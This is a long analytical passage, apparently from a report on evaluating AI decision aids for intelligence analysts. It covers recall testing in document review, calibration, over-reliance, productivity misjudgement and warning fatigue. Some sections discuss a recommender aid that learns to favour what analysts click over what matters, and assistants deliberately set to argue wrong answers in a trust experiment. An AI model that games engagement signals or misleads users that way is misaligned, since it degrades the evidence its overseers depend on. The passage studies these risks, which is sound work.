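Real reviews show large gaps too. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) examines reviews in an Irish lawsuit. In five comparisons that ACEDS lists, sampling only the discarded documents overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In the worst case, that method put recall at 91%, while a sample of all the piles put it at 55%.

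An even clearer case is a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, described in Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*. A team of 24 reviewers used ranking software on 45,004 documents from a public archive about opioids. The sample of discarded documents contained nothing relevant, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert who didn't know the team's classifications then judged a random sample of the whole collection, which put recall at 64%. According to the passage that ACEDS quotes, both figures were correct for what they measured. The ranking had put the relevant documents in front of the reviewers, who rejected many of them.

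The warning desk needs to measure these two losses separately. If nine of ten important reports reach the top 200 and analysts recognise seven of them, the desk's final recall is 70%. A perfect check of the unread pile would find only one of the three missed reports, because the other two were in the top 200 and analysts didn't recognise them. A better ranking aid would therefore address the smaller loss.

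In the same Redgrave study, a generative AI tool that classified the documents itself found 88% of the relevant ones. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) reports 89% recall for the same product, but measured against human reviewers' decisions. If those reviewers missed as much as the Redgrave team did, a tool could closely match their decisions and still miss many relevant documents.

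Such tools also search only what earlier filters let through. Suppose a keyword search keeps half of the relevant documents and the next step finds 70% of those. The whole process then has a recall of 35%, but a test of the second step alone would not show this. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn ran 25 keyword searches and gave only the results to an AI tool. The plaintiffs wanted estimates of what the tool had missed. A US judge refused their request in July 2026 because they had not identified a specific deficiency (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*). This rule keeps down the cost of lawsuits, but the best evidence of a deficiency may be in the documents that the plaintiffs can't see. An intelligence service would have the same problem if it waited for analysts to complain about specific missing reports, but it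 can order a random check without a judge's permission.

*Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) uses modelling and two data sets to argue that, even at moderate recall, the documents a search misses are unlikely to contain new topics. That is plausible for a company's emails, where many people discuss the same events, and it suggests that many of the missed documents don't matter. The argument is less reassuring for a desk with ten important reports a shift, where a warning may come from a single source and contradict everything else.

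### Seeded reports and different orderings

A tester can also add reports of known importance to the stream and record where the aid ranks them. If a desk adds 20 over several weeks and 18 reach the top 200, that suggests a recall of 90% for reports of this kind, though with only 20 the true figure could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The added reports should include some that come from unfamiliar sources, are awkwardly translated or contradict the prevailing view, since an aid may handle typical reports well and these badly.

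To test the analysts rather than the aid, the tester fixes a seeded report at rank 250 or 600 and sees whether anyone opens it. If nobody ever does, a rule telling analysts to "look further down the list when necessary" offers no protection. In both versions of the test, the tester has to withdraw each seeded report before it can reach a commander.

Seeds measure only the kinds of report that the tester thought of. Giving two teams the same reports in different orders can reveal other kinds. Suppose one team finds eight important reports and the other finds six, with five found by both. The second team found five-eighths of the first team's reports. If it also found five-eighths of all the important reports, the total is 9.6 (six divided by five-eighths). The teams have found nine between them, so perhaps one is still missing. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted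 Review* (2024) uses a more sophisticated estimate of this type to decide when a document review can stop, and reports good results in simulations.

The calculation assumes that the two orderings miss different things. If both aids rank reports from a certain source too low, both teams will overlook them, and the estimate will be falsely reassuring. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) gives a small example. Four workflows screened titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read in full, and all four rejected the same 209 records, 18.5% of the total. A later run with a newer language model kept 13 of these. The researchers rechecked those 13 and found that 11 were clearly irrelevant but two deserved a full reading. Nobody had read those two in full, so it is unknown whether they belonged in the review. The researchers did not recheck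 the other 196, which may include more papers that deserved a full reading.

Testers can also vary the ranking to find out whether a hidden report would have changed the final judgement. They place the report about live ammunition at rank 20 for one randomly chosen group of analysts and at rank 500 for another. If the first group puts the chance of an attack at 60% and the second at 25%, the lower rank has reduced the estimate by 35 percentage points. A recall test would not measure this effect, because it would count the report as one miss among many.

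### Dissent lost in a summary

An aid that answers questions or writes summaries usually selects documents first and then writes from them. It can lose a dissenting report at either step. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari distinguish a passage the aid never retrieved from one it retrieved but did not use. Their sampling method measures only the first kind of loss.

*NitiBench* (2025), a test of AI systems on Thai legal questions, measures how much relevant evidence a system retrieves but leaves out of its answer. It subtracts the share of relevant documents that the answer cited from the share that the system retrieved. A tester could do the same with dissenting reports. Suppose there are 50 sets of reports, each with one important dissent. If the aid retrieves the dissent in 45 cases but mentions it in only 30, recall falls from 90% to 60% between retrieval and summary. A better search could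 recover at most five of the 20 missing dissents, because the aid retrieved the other 15 and then left them out of the summary.

Linking each sentence to its source doesn't solve this problem, because an omitted report has no sentence in the summary to link from. An answer can also cover the right points without citing any of the right documents, and *NitiBench* counts such cases separately. The system may have relied on its training or guessed correctly. A tester who grades only whether the summary sounds complete would miss both problems.

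The analyst's question affects what counts as an omission. A summary of "what the army is doing" can reasonably leave out one weak report among forty, but a summary of the evidence on whether an attack is coming should include it. Testers therefore need to decide in advance which reports a good summary must mention, preferably by asking experts who haven't seen the aid's summary.

### When the aid learns from its readers

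So far the aid's ranking has stayed the same from one shift to the next, but many commercial recommenders adjust their rankings to what users click, read or rate highly. In *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, Stray (2023) considers how such adjustments would affect intelligence work. The US Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which funded the article, had challenged researchers to automatically produce a daily report for each intelligence worker, similar in format to the President's Daily Brief.

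A small, accidental difference in ranking can grow until it hides evidence. Suppose the aid happens to rank reports about a land border slightly above equally important reports about a navy. Analysts open more of the border reports because people tend to open what comes first. The aid counts each opening as a sign of value and moves border reports further up. If it also learns from colleagues' choices, the whole desk may end up focusing on the border. Naval reports that fall below the reading limit get no clicks, so the aid receives no evidence that they matter.

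A developer who checks the aid against analysts' clicks will see it keep improving, because it gets better at predicting what they open. Meanwhile, the analysts may be reading a smaller share of the important reports.

Stray describes a slower feedback loop through intelligence collection. Analysts who read mostly about the border ask for more satellite passes and sources there. The next month's reports then do contain more about the border, and even a fair sample of the unread ones would contain little about the navy. Stray borrows a comparison from Paul Pillar's writing on the intelligence about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Pillar described a field of rocks in which analysts don't have time to turn over every rock. When policymakers keep asking about certain rocks, the amount of reporting on them makes what lies underneath seem a bigger part of the problem than it is. Pillar was writing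 about political pressure, but Stray argues that software could distort the choice of rocks in a similar way.

Stray argues mostly by analogy. He reports no measurements of analysts, and the simulations he cites typically assume that people come to prefer whatever they have already seen. He notes that evidence from real platforms is much less conclusive. The Redgrave study of legal ranking software shows one way a feedback loop can form. The software learned from reviewers' decisions, so when a reviewer wrongly rejected a relevant document, the next round of training used that rejection as a correct example.

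Stray proposes that people regularly rate the quality of a sample of the aid's output, perhaps with the IC Rating Scale, which US intelligence services can use to judge whether a report meets their analytic standards. Managers could use the ratings to monitor the aid and to compare versions before adopting one. Developers could train a model to predict the ratings and use its predictions to rank new reports. YouTube and Facebook already do something similar with user surveys. Stray gives less weight to settings that let analysts adjust the ranking, because few people use them, and those who do must first notice that something is wrong.

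The ratings would take a lot of skilled people's time, and Stray leaves open who would do them and which scale would suit. At best, they would make the aid as unbiased as a careful human rater. It also follows from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's proof that raters who see only the aid's output can tell when a report is poor but not when a better one is missing. Some of the reports they rate should therefore come from a random sample of the unread ones. Those ratings would show what the aid is missing and give it examples to learn from that its own ranking had not selected.

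## False confidence: misjudging one's own accuracy and reliance

An analyst who never saw an important report may feel as sure of a judgement as one who read everything. Commanders act on the analyst's confidence as well as the judgement, so a test of a decision aid has to check both.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident in each of 100 judgements, and 75 of them are right. The analyst is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A commander who relied on the stated confidence would expect about 10 mistakes, but there would be 25.

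An analyst may overestimate an AI aid's accuracy, for example by believing it is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 85%. The analyst may also misjudge the aid's influence, for example by saying it made no difference when their estimates moved 40% of the way towards the aid's. Testers have to measure these errors separately, because an analyst can know an aid's accuracy and still not notice how much it sways them.

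### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, a tester groups judgements by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with the share that proved right. An invented analyst might have this record:

| Stated confidence | Judgements | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 15 points too confident |
| 60% | 100 | 65 | 5 points not confident enough |

On average this analyst was 75% confident and 70% right, which looks like a small error because the two differences partly cancel out. Researchers often use the expected calibration error instead:

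expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of judgements in the group × size of the difference)

Here the measure is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5, or 10 points. It does not show direction, so testers should publish the table as well.

Good calibration isn't enough to make confidence useful. An analyst who says "70%" about everything and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the commander can't tell which judgements to trust. The analyst also needs discrimination, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. Researchers measure this with AUC, the metric used in the Stanford X-ray experiment. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The analyst in the table scores 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 of random guessing.

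Both measures need many judgements with known answers. An analyst who is right 90% of the time will get at least two wrong out of eight about 19% of the time, and at least five wrong out of twenty about 4% of the time. A manager who sees six right out of eight therefore has little reason to call the analyst overconfident.

It isn't clear that working with AI generally makes people more overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their performance by about four. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no such effect among 704 people who predicted their scores on a six-question test. Those who had worked with AI alone underestimated their scores by 0.53 questions, and those without AI by 0.93. The differences between the five groups were not significant.

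### Counting the same report twice

An analyst can become overconfident without misreading anything, by treating the aid's agreement as new evidence. Suppose the analyst thinks a neighbouring army is equally likely to be preparing an attack or an exercise, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 1. An intercepted order for field hospitals is four times as likely before an attack as before an exercise, so it multiplies the odds by 4, to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of an attack.

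The aid then reports that its own evidence also multiplies the odds by 4. The correct conclusion depends on where that evidence came from:

| What the aid relied on | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, independent report | 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 | 94% |
| The same intercepted order | 1 × 4 = 4 to 1 | 80% |

An analyst who says 94% when the correct answer is 80% is stating a 6% chance of being wrong instead of 20%. If this happened in every such case, the analyst would be overconfident by 14 points. When the analyst's evidence partly overlaps with the aid's, the correct answer is between 80% and 94%. For example, if they share one report that doubles the odds, and each also has a separate report that doubles them, even odds become 8 to 1, or 89%.

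The radiologists in the X-ray experiment appear to have counted evidence twice in this way. Intelligence analysts may find double counting harder to avoid, because an aid that has processed thousands of reports may not show which ones mattered. Agreement has some value even when the evidence is the same, since it suggests that the analyst didn't misread the report. But it doesn't protect against a false report, and a hostile service that plants one would get it counted twice.

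A tester can detect double counting by giving two groups of analysts different versions of a case. In the first version the aid uses the analyst's own report, and in the second it uses an independent report of equal strength. If the analysts can see which report the aid used, the second group should be noticeably more confident. If both groups say 94%, the first group is ignoring the overlap.

### Too much confidence in the aid

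People often judge a chatbot's answer by the quality of its explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 members of the US public language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these ratings with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

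The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, but people who read the standard explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were right more often than they were. The researchers had picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only about half right. People who expected a chatbot to do as well as it usually does would have looked overconfident for that reason alone. The choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling good answers from bad, but most of them lacked the specialist knowledge the questions required. The experiment used older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o).

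People got better at telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones when the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. An analyst who knows that an answer is doubtful still needs another way to find the right one.

Experience with an aid corrects a mistaken view of it only if people find out whether the aid was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. On the first four, the researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

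When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned which assistants to trust. Assistants with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for assistants that had always been wrong. When participants did not see the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no reliable difference between good and bad assistants.

The questions were hard (students in an earlier trial got 47% right when choosing between two options), and five conversations are not many. An analyst who knows the subject might notice a consistently bad aid sooner. But without feedback, intelligence analysts may learn less about an aid from years of daily use than from one afternoon of cases with known answers.

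### Experiments with intelligence staff

*The Devil You Don’t Know* (Hood, 2023) compared what intelligence staff said about their reliance on an AI with what they did. Stephen Hood, of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, ran the experiments during a fellowship at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence personnel.

In one experiment, imagery analysts with about eight years' experience on average counted four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images. Of the 75 who started, 47 finished. In another, business analysts and editors who worked or had worked for the agency counted spelling and grammatical errors in texts. Of the 124 who started, 83 finished.

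Participants believed that an AI was counting too, but Hood drew its numbers at random from a range centred on the correct count. The advice was therefore right on average, though any one number could be too high or too low. He measured accuracy by the distance between a participant's answer and the correct count, and reliance by the distance between the answer and the AI's number. In a survey at the end, participants rated their reliance on a scale from 1 to 7.

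Hood also varied how the AI presented its advice. Some participants saw only a number, while others saw a table of statistics for six models, with instructions for finding the model that fitted best. Hood calls the table "high explainability", but it looked like the output of a statistics program and gave no reason for counting any particular car.

Imagery analysts who saw the table missed the correct count by an average of 3.9 cars, compared with 6.1 for those who saw only a number (p = 0.03). The advice was random in both formats, so better advice can't explain the difference. People may have counted more carefully when the AI's answer was harder to read. Those who saw only a number reported relying on the AI somewhat more (3.7 against 3.4, p = 0.06), but their answers were no closer to the AI's.

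In the editing experiment, half of the participants could choose the format, and about two-thirds of them chose the plain number. The other half had to use the format they were given. The results were:

| Format | Average distance from the correct count | Average distance from the AI's number |
|---|---|---|
| Plain number, no choice | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Plain number, chosen | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Table, no choice | 3.0 | 3.5 |
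| Table, chosen | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Participants who could not choose a format did worse with the plain number than with the table, while those who could choose did about equally well with either. Having a choice raised reported reliance from 3.1 to 4.1, a large change on a seven-point scale, but did not significantly change how close people's answers were to the AI's. A manager who saw only the survey would have concluded that letting analysts choose a format makes them rely more on the aid.

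The most serious of several weaknesses in these experiments is uneven dropout. Of the participants with a choice, 89% finished the editing task, compared with 45% of those without one. Hood treats this difference as evidence that choice made people more engaged, which is plausible. But it also means the two groups were no longer comparable by the end, since the people who gave up may have differed from those who stayed.

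The survey is also a problem because only one of its four statements was about the participant's own behaviour ("I relied on the AI Agent's recommendations"). The others were about whether using the AI's information was a good idea, whether someone would do well to rely on it and whether it was a reliable source. A higher score may therefore mean that people approved of the AI more, not that they misjudged their own reliance.

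Hood's measure of actual reliance is also flawed, because it is affected by how accurately people count. Suppose an image contains 10 sedans and the AI says 14. Two people ignore the AI, and one correctly counts 10 while the other counts 6. Their answers are four and eight away from the AI's number, so the accurate counter appears to rely on the AI more. Because the advice was random, Hood could have avoided this problem by comparing the counts of people who saw high and low numbers for the same image.

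Some of the statistics are also unreliable. Hood reports effect sizes as high as 8.16, where 0.8 normally counts as large, apparently because he divided by the uncertainty of each average instead of the spread between people. For the editing experiment, his two tables disagree about which format raised reported reliance, and the labels in one appear to be swapped. The finding about choice is the same in both tables.

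Hood's other two experiments tested 103 and 157 members of the public recruited online, not intelligence staff. Participants used posters to decide whether to produce imaginary films, and earned money for agreeing with the majority. Hood made some of them feel like experts by giving them useful tips before a quiz. Those made to feel like non-experts followed the AI more often when its advice switched between words and percentages after the practice round. Hood calls this effect significant in both experiments, although the p-value in the first was 0.068, above the usual limit of 0.05.

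In the second film experiment, participants who followed the AI more also reported relying on it more. Hood concludes that this reliance was conscious. That doesn't follow, because participants were asked about it only after the task, and they may have remembered agreeing with the AI without having been aware of its influence at the time.

These experiments are valuable mainly because they tested intelligence staff on tasks like their own. They give some evidence that a survey score can rise without a matching change in behaviour, but they don't establish that analysts generally misjudge how much they rely on an aid. The experiments also had no group working without AI.

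### Believed and measured savings

People can misjudge how much an aid helps them even when they know the work very well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the AI evaluation organisation METR studied 16 software developers working on projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks.

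The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The slowdown result is now out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) reported a second experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because some developers refused to take part so they wouldn't have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

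METR (2025) considered its finding of a slowdown less robust than its finding that people are bad at estimating the speedup. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in task time was 2% to 39%, so the developers' belief that they had saved 20% was well outside it. The second experiment is too unreliable to show whether developers still overestimate their savings.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar error in three studies with 2,691 participants and much simpler tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. People predicted that AI would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but the actual saving was 7.5 seconds and not statistically significant. On the easier tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower, largely because writing a prompt took so long. People were quite accurate at predicting how long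 they would take without AI.

They also underestimated how often people would use AI. One group predicted they would use it for 33% of tasks, while another group, given the choice, used it for 47%. Because these were different people, the study shows that the average prediction was too low, but not that any particular person misjudged themselves.

Using AI didn't correct the error. People assigned to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who started without it. They also became more inclined to believe it saved time. An agency that asks its most frequent users whether an aid is worth keeping may therefore get too favourable an answer.

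### What surveys can measure

Even an analyst who remembers everything correctly can't report the most important part of reliance, which is whether they followed the aid at the right times. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) scores people separately on right and wrong advice, as the team formula does. Suppose two analysts each judge 100 yes-or-no cases with an aid that is right on 80:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed | Final judgements right |
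|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 70 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Analyst B | 50 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 70 | 50 |

Both analysts can truthfully report in a survey that they followed the aid 70% of the time, and they may be equally satisfied with it. Only a comparison with the correct answers shows that analyst B would do much better by accepting everything the aid says. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore defines appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

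Self-reports of reliance are somewhat informative. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance followed the AI's advice more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Self-reports therefore account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, which is too little for judging an individual analyst.

*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people misremember which ideas and text they produced with AI and which they produced alone. Their confidence only modestly predicted whether they remembered correctly, and did so especially poorly when they had used AI for only part of the work. Analysts who draft with an aid and revise by hand work this way. A record of what the aid suggested and what the analyst changed is therefore better evidence of how much the analyst relied on it than an interview a month later.

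Surveys are still worth running because they are cheap and can reach far more people than an experiment. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. For example, someone might use AI to spend minutes instead of a day on a chart that the project hardly needed. Measuring only the time spent would show a large saving. METR doubts the size of the reported gains, partly because its own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, reported the smallest gains.

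A survey can also show why analysts avoid an aid, which warnings confuse them and how they use it in ways its designers didn't intend. But a survey given at the end misses people who quit. Hood gave his at the end, so the 34 people who had no choice of format and abandoned the editing task were never asked what they disliked about it.

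## Caveat fatigue: when warnings stop working

One possible remedy for false confidence is to warn people that the aid may be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) notes that all the major chatbot platforms carry such warnings and that users often accept wrong answers anyway.

Caveat fatigue is the declining effect of warnings and uncertainty notes on people who see them often. For example, in January an analyst might check the original report whenever the aid marks a summary "low confidence". By June she might check the originals for those summaries no more often than for any others, even though the mark predicts errors as well as it did before.

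She isn't overloaded, because she still has time to check. She doesn't have alert fatigue either, which comes from too many calls to act. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* defines alert fatigue as a rise in dismissed alerts together with a shift from deliberate to habitual judgement. A caveat only qualifies a piece of information, so she can skip it without dismissing anything. If the mark had never helped to identify errors, ignoring it would simply be sensible.

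Caveat fatigue has no settled literature. The evidence comes from research on computer security warnings, hospital alerts and AI disclaimers, so how far it applies to analysts is partly guesswork.

### When a caveat carries information

Suppose an aid summarises 100 foreign-language reports a day and makes a serious error in ten of them. If every summary carries the note "may contain errors", the note is true but doesn't help an analyst choose which ones to check. A note that appears on only some summaries can help:

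| | Summaries | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note on every summary | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Selective note: summaries with it | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Selective note: summaries without it | 80 | 4 | 5% |

The selective note appears on a fifth of the summaries, and those summaries contain 60% of the errors. An analyst with time to check 20 summaries would find an average of two errors by choosing at random and six by checking those with the note.

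Whether she should check at all depends on the costs. Suppose a check takes six minutes and always reveals an error, and each error she misses takes 40 minutes to put right later:

| What she checks | Checking | Putting errors right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 400 minutes | 400 minutes |
| Everything | 600 minutes | 0 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Only summaries with the selective note | 120 minutes | 160 minutes | 280 minutes |

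Checking saves time on average when the error rate is above 15% (six minutes per check divided by 40 minutes wasted per missed error). If every summary carries the note, the error rate is 10% throughout, so she should check none of them. Ignoring the note is then reasonable, though a manager might call it fatigue. If a missed error wasted 200 minutes, the threshold would be 3%, and she should check every summary, with or without the note. A caveat therefore helps her decide what to check only when the error rates with and without it fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

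A note on every summary can correct a newcomer's mistaken view of the aid, but repeating it adds little once they know this. Similarly, the "machine-generated" template on the US imagery agency's automated products helps readers distinguish those products from analysts' work but not find the faulty ones. Putting the note on only some summaries has its own risk, because people may assume that summaries without it are safe, and four of the ten errors are in those summaries.

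### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation is a declining response to a repeated stimulus. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure habituation to computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings dropped sharply, even though it partly recovered between days. It dropped substantially less when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

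People may look less at a familiar warning because they already know what it means, so whether they still heed it is a better measure. In a three-week field study by the same group, described by BYU News, people heeded privacy warnings on their own phones substantially less as the weeks went by.

Habituation may also spread from one kind of message to another. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues are concerned that people used to routine notifications also respond less to security warnings. A dozen harmless notices about file formats and machine translation could likewise make an analyst respond less to the one that matters.

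These findings may not transfer exactly to AI caveats, because a security warning usually interrupts people and makes them click, whereas a caveat sits beside the text. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested something closer, using a browser extension to show people warnings about risks while they used ChatGPT or Claude. Every participant used the chatbots first without visible warnings and then with them, so a change in behaviour could also have come from different tasks or from knowing what the study was about. The paper recommends limiting redundant warnings, but says that only longer trials can establish whether people keep paying attention once the novelty wears off.

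### Overridden hospital alerts

Hospitals have much more data on ignored warnings, because their software records when a doctor overrides an alert. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so that doctors also miss alerts that could prevent harm.

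A high override rate isn't proof of fatigue, however. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a doctor may override an alert because it is a duplicate, concerns a known exception or conflicts with a justified decision. One hospital in the drug-safety review averaged 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them insignificant. That leaves about four that mattered. If doctors there had overridden 42 of the 48, close to the median rate, the six they accepted could have included all four or none. The override rate would be the same either way. (The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts, which staff accepted more readily.)

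Removing useless alerts is hard because doctors disagree about which ones are safe to remove. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes a machine-learning model that predicted which alerts doctors would override with 91% to 96% accuracy. That accuracy is less impressive where doctors override 87% of alerts, because a model that always predicted "override" would be right 87% of the time. Removing the alerts that doctors ignore would also remove any they should have heeded, making those mistakes permanent.

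Alerts can keep their effect for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a narrow alert for patients whose genes affect how their bodies break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The yearly override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no significant trend.

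The doctors also seem to have distinguished between cases. They overrode 30% of alerts for patients with the more serious genetic variant and 39% for the rest. They overrode 60% for patients whose records showed earlier use of such painkillers and, by subtraction, about 4% for everyone else. Perhaps they reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before could take it again, though the figures don't show whether they were right. The whole data set had fewer than two alerts a day, so most doctors probably saw this one too rarely to tire of it. The result is therefore weak evidence that people resist habituation, but it suggests that a rare and specific warning can keep working.

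### Uncertainty notes on chatbot answers

Developers can replace a standing disclaimer with an estimate of how uncertain each answer is. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 192 people who had no medical occupation. Each person judged eight difficult medical questions with the help of a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw doubtful words shaded red, and a fourth saw no estimate. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

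None of the estimates made people significantly more accurate. All four groups were right between 62% and 66% of the time. The estimates did change what people did, though not always in the direction one would hope:

- People who saw shaded words agreed with the chatbot 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no estimate.
- People who saw a score for each step clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without an estimate, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%.

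A separate analysis in the same paper gives much lower click rates for the step-by-step group, so the size of that drop is uncertain. The step-by-step group did aim its searches better. They searched for 34% of the questions the chatbot got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while people without an estimate showed no significant difference between the two. The step-by-step group may have relied on the estimates instead of checking for themselves, which would be reasonable if the estimates were good. But Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to show how current methods behave, so they deliberately didn't select answers for the quality of their estimates, and such estimates are often overconfident when the answer is wrong.

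A caveat's effect also depends on its wording. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. Signs of openness can also backfire. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) mentions research in which a medium level of stated uncertainty increased trust.

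Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, suggests that some people read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One participant said it made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence. The survey had only 52 participants, and its main measure is doubtful. When asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them, participants gave an average of 3.12 out of 5 even for texts without one, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for texts with one.

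This evidence comes from people's first encounters with a note, within one sitting, so it doesn't show what they would do after seeing the same note for six months.

### What British officials wanted to know

An analyst's caveats also have to reach the person who acts on the judgement. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied this in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, carried out at the Alan Turing Institute for the British intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for UK ministers and officials. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and other government officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials dealt with an imaginary threat to an election, using invented results from an AI classifier.

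The officials scrutinised the AI's results much more than they normally would other intelligence. They wanted to know whether non-AI sources supported the results, and whether anyone had tested and approved the model. They were more willing to believe that AI could detect an event than that it could explain the cause. Only a minority asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained the model or how it had performed in the past. These officials led the discussion, and the others could not follow parts of it. One official with little technical knowledge did not feel confident enough to make any decision.

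Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend explaining AI-derived intelligence in layers. The assessment should be clear to someone with no technical knowledge, and a technical annex on the system's performance and limits should be available on request. Experts should offer short, optional briefings before high-stakes meetings. They also recommend standard wording for AI-related caveats, and guidance on when to mention AI at all. If AI was used only to corroborate a source, a caveat may be clutter, and too much detail about a tool could lead readers to give its results more weight.

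This is sensible advice, but the study recorded what officials asked for and didn't measure whether any format improved their decisions. The officials also knew that researchers were watching them. Layering also works only if readers ask for the next layer, which the least knowledgeable may be least likely to do.

Hughes and colleagues expect officials to want less assurance as they get used to AI, and think the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. Demand for briefings could fall because officials have good reasons to trust the systems by then, or because they have just stopped noticing the caveats, and the fall alone would not show which.

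### How a caveat gets lost

Hughes and colleagues also describe how to condense technical caveats before they reach a minister. The analyst starts with several measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data. These are reduced to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating helps the analyst choose standard terms for how likely a judgement is and how much confidence to place in it.

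Suppose software that looks for missile launchers detects 90% of them in daylight images and 40% in night images. If half the images are of each kind, its overall detection rate is 65%, and the analyst gives it a medium rating. The minister reads that the software found no launchers at a base, "with medium confidence". But all the images of that base were taken at night, when the software misses most launchers. The analyst's screen showed this, but the final report includes only the rating based on the average.

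Readers with little time need short reports, and simplifying does no harm if the analyst has already allowed for the weakness in this case. But each person in the chain may shorten a caveat in a reasonable way until nobody can tell what it was about. According to Hughes and colleagues, the Butler Review of 2004 found that key British judgements before the Iraq war did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence, and no AI was involved.

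A tester can look for such losses by giving two groups of analysts the same case, one with night images and the other with daylight images. If both groups' final reports to the minister express the same confidence, the caveat was lost before it reached the minister.

### When disclosing a weakness helped

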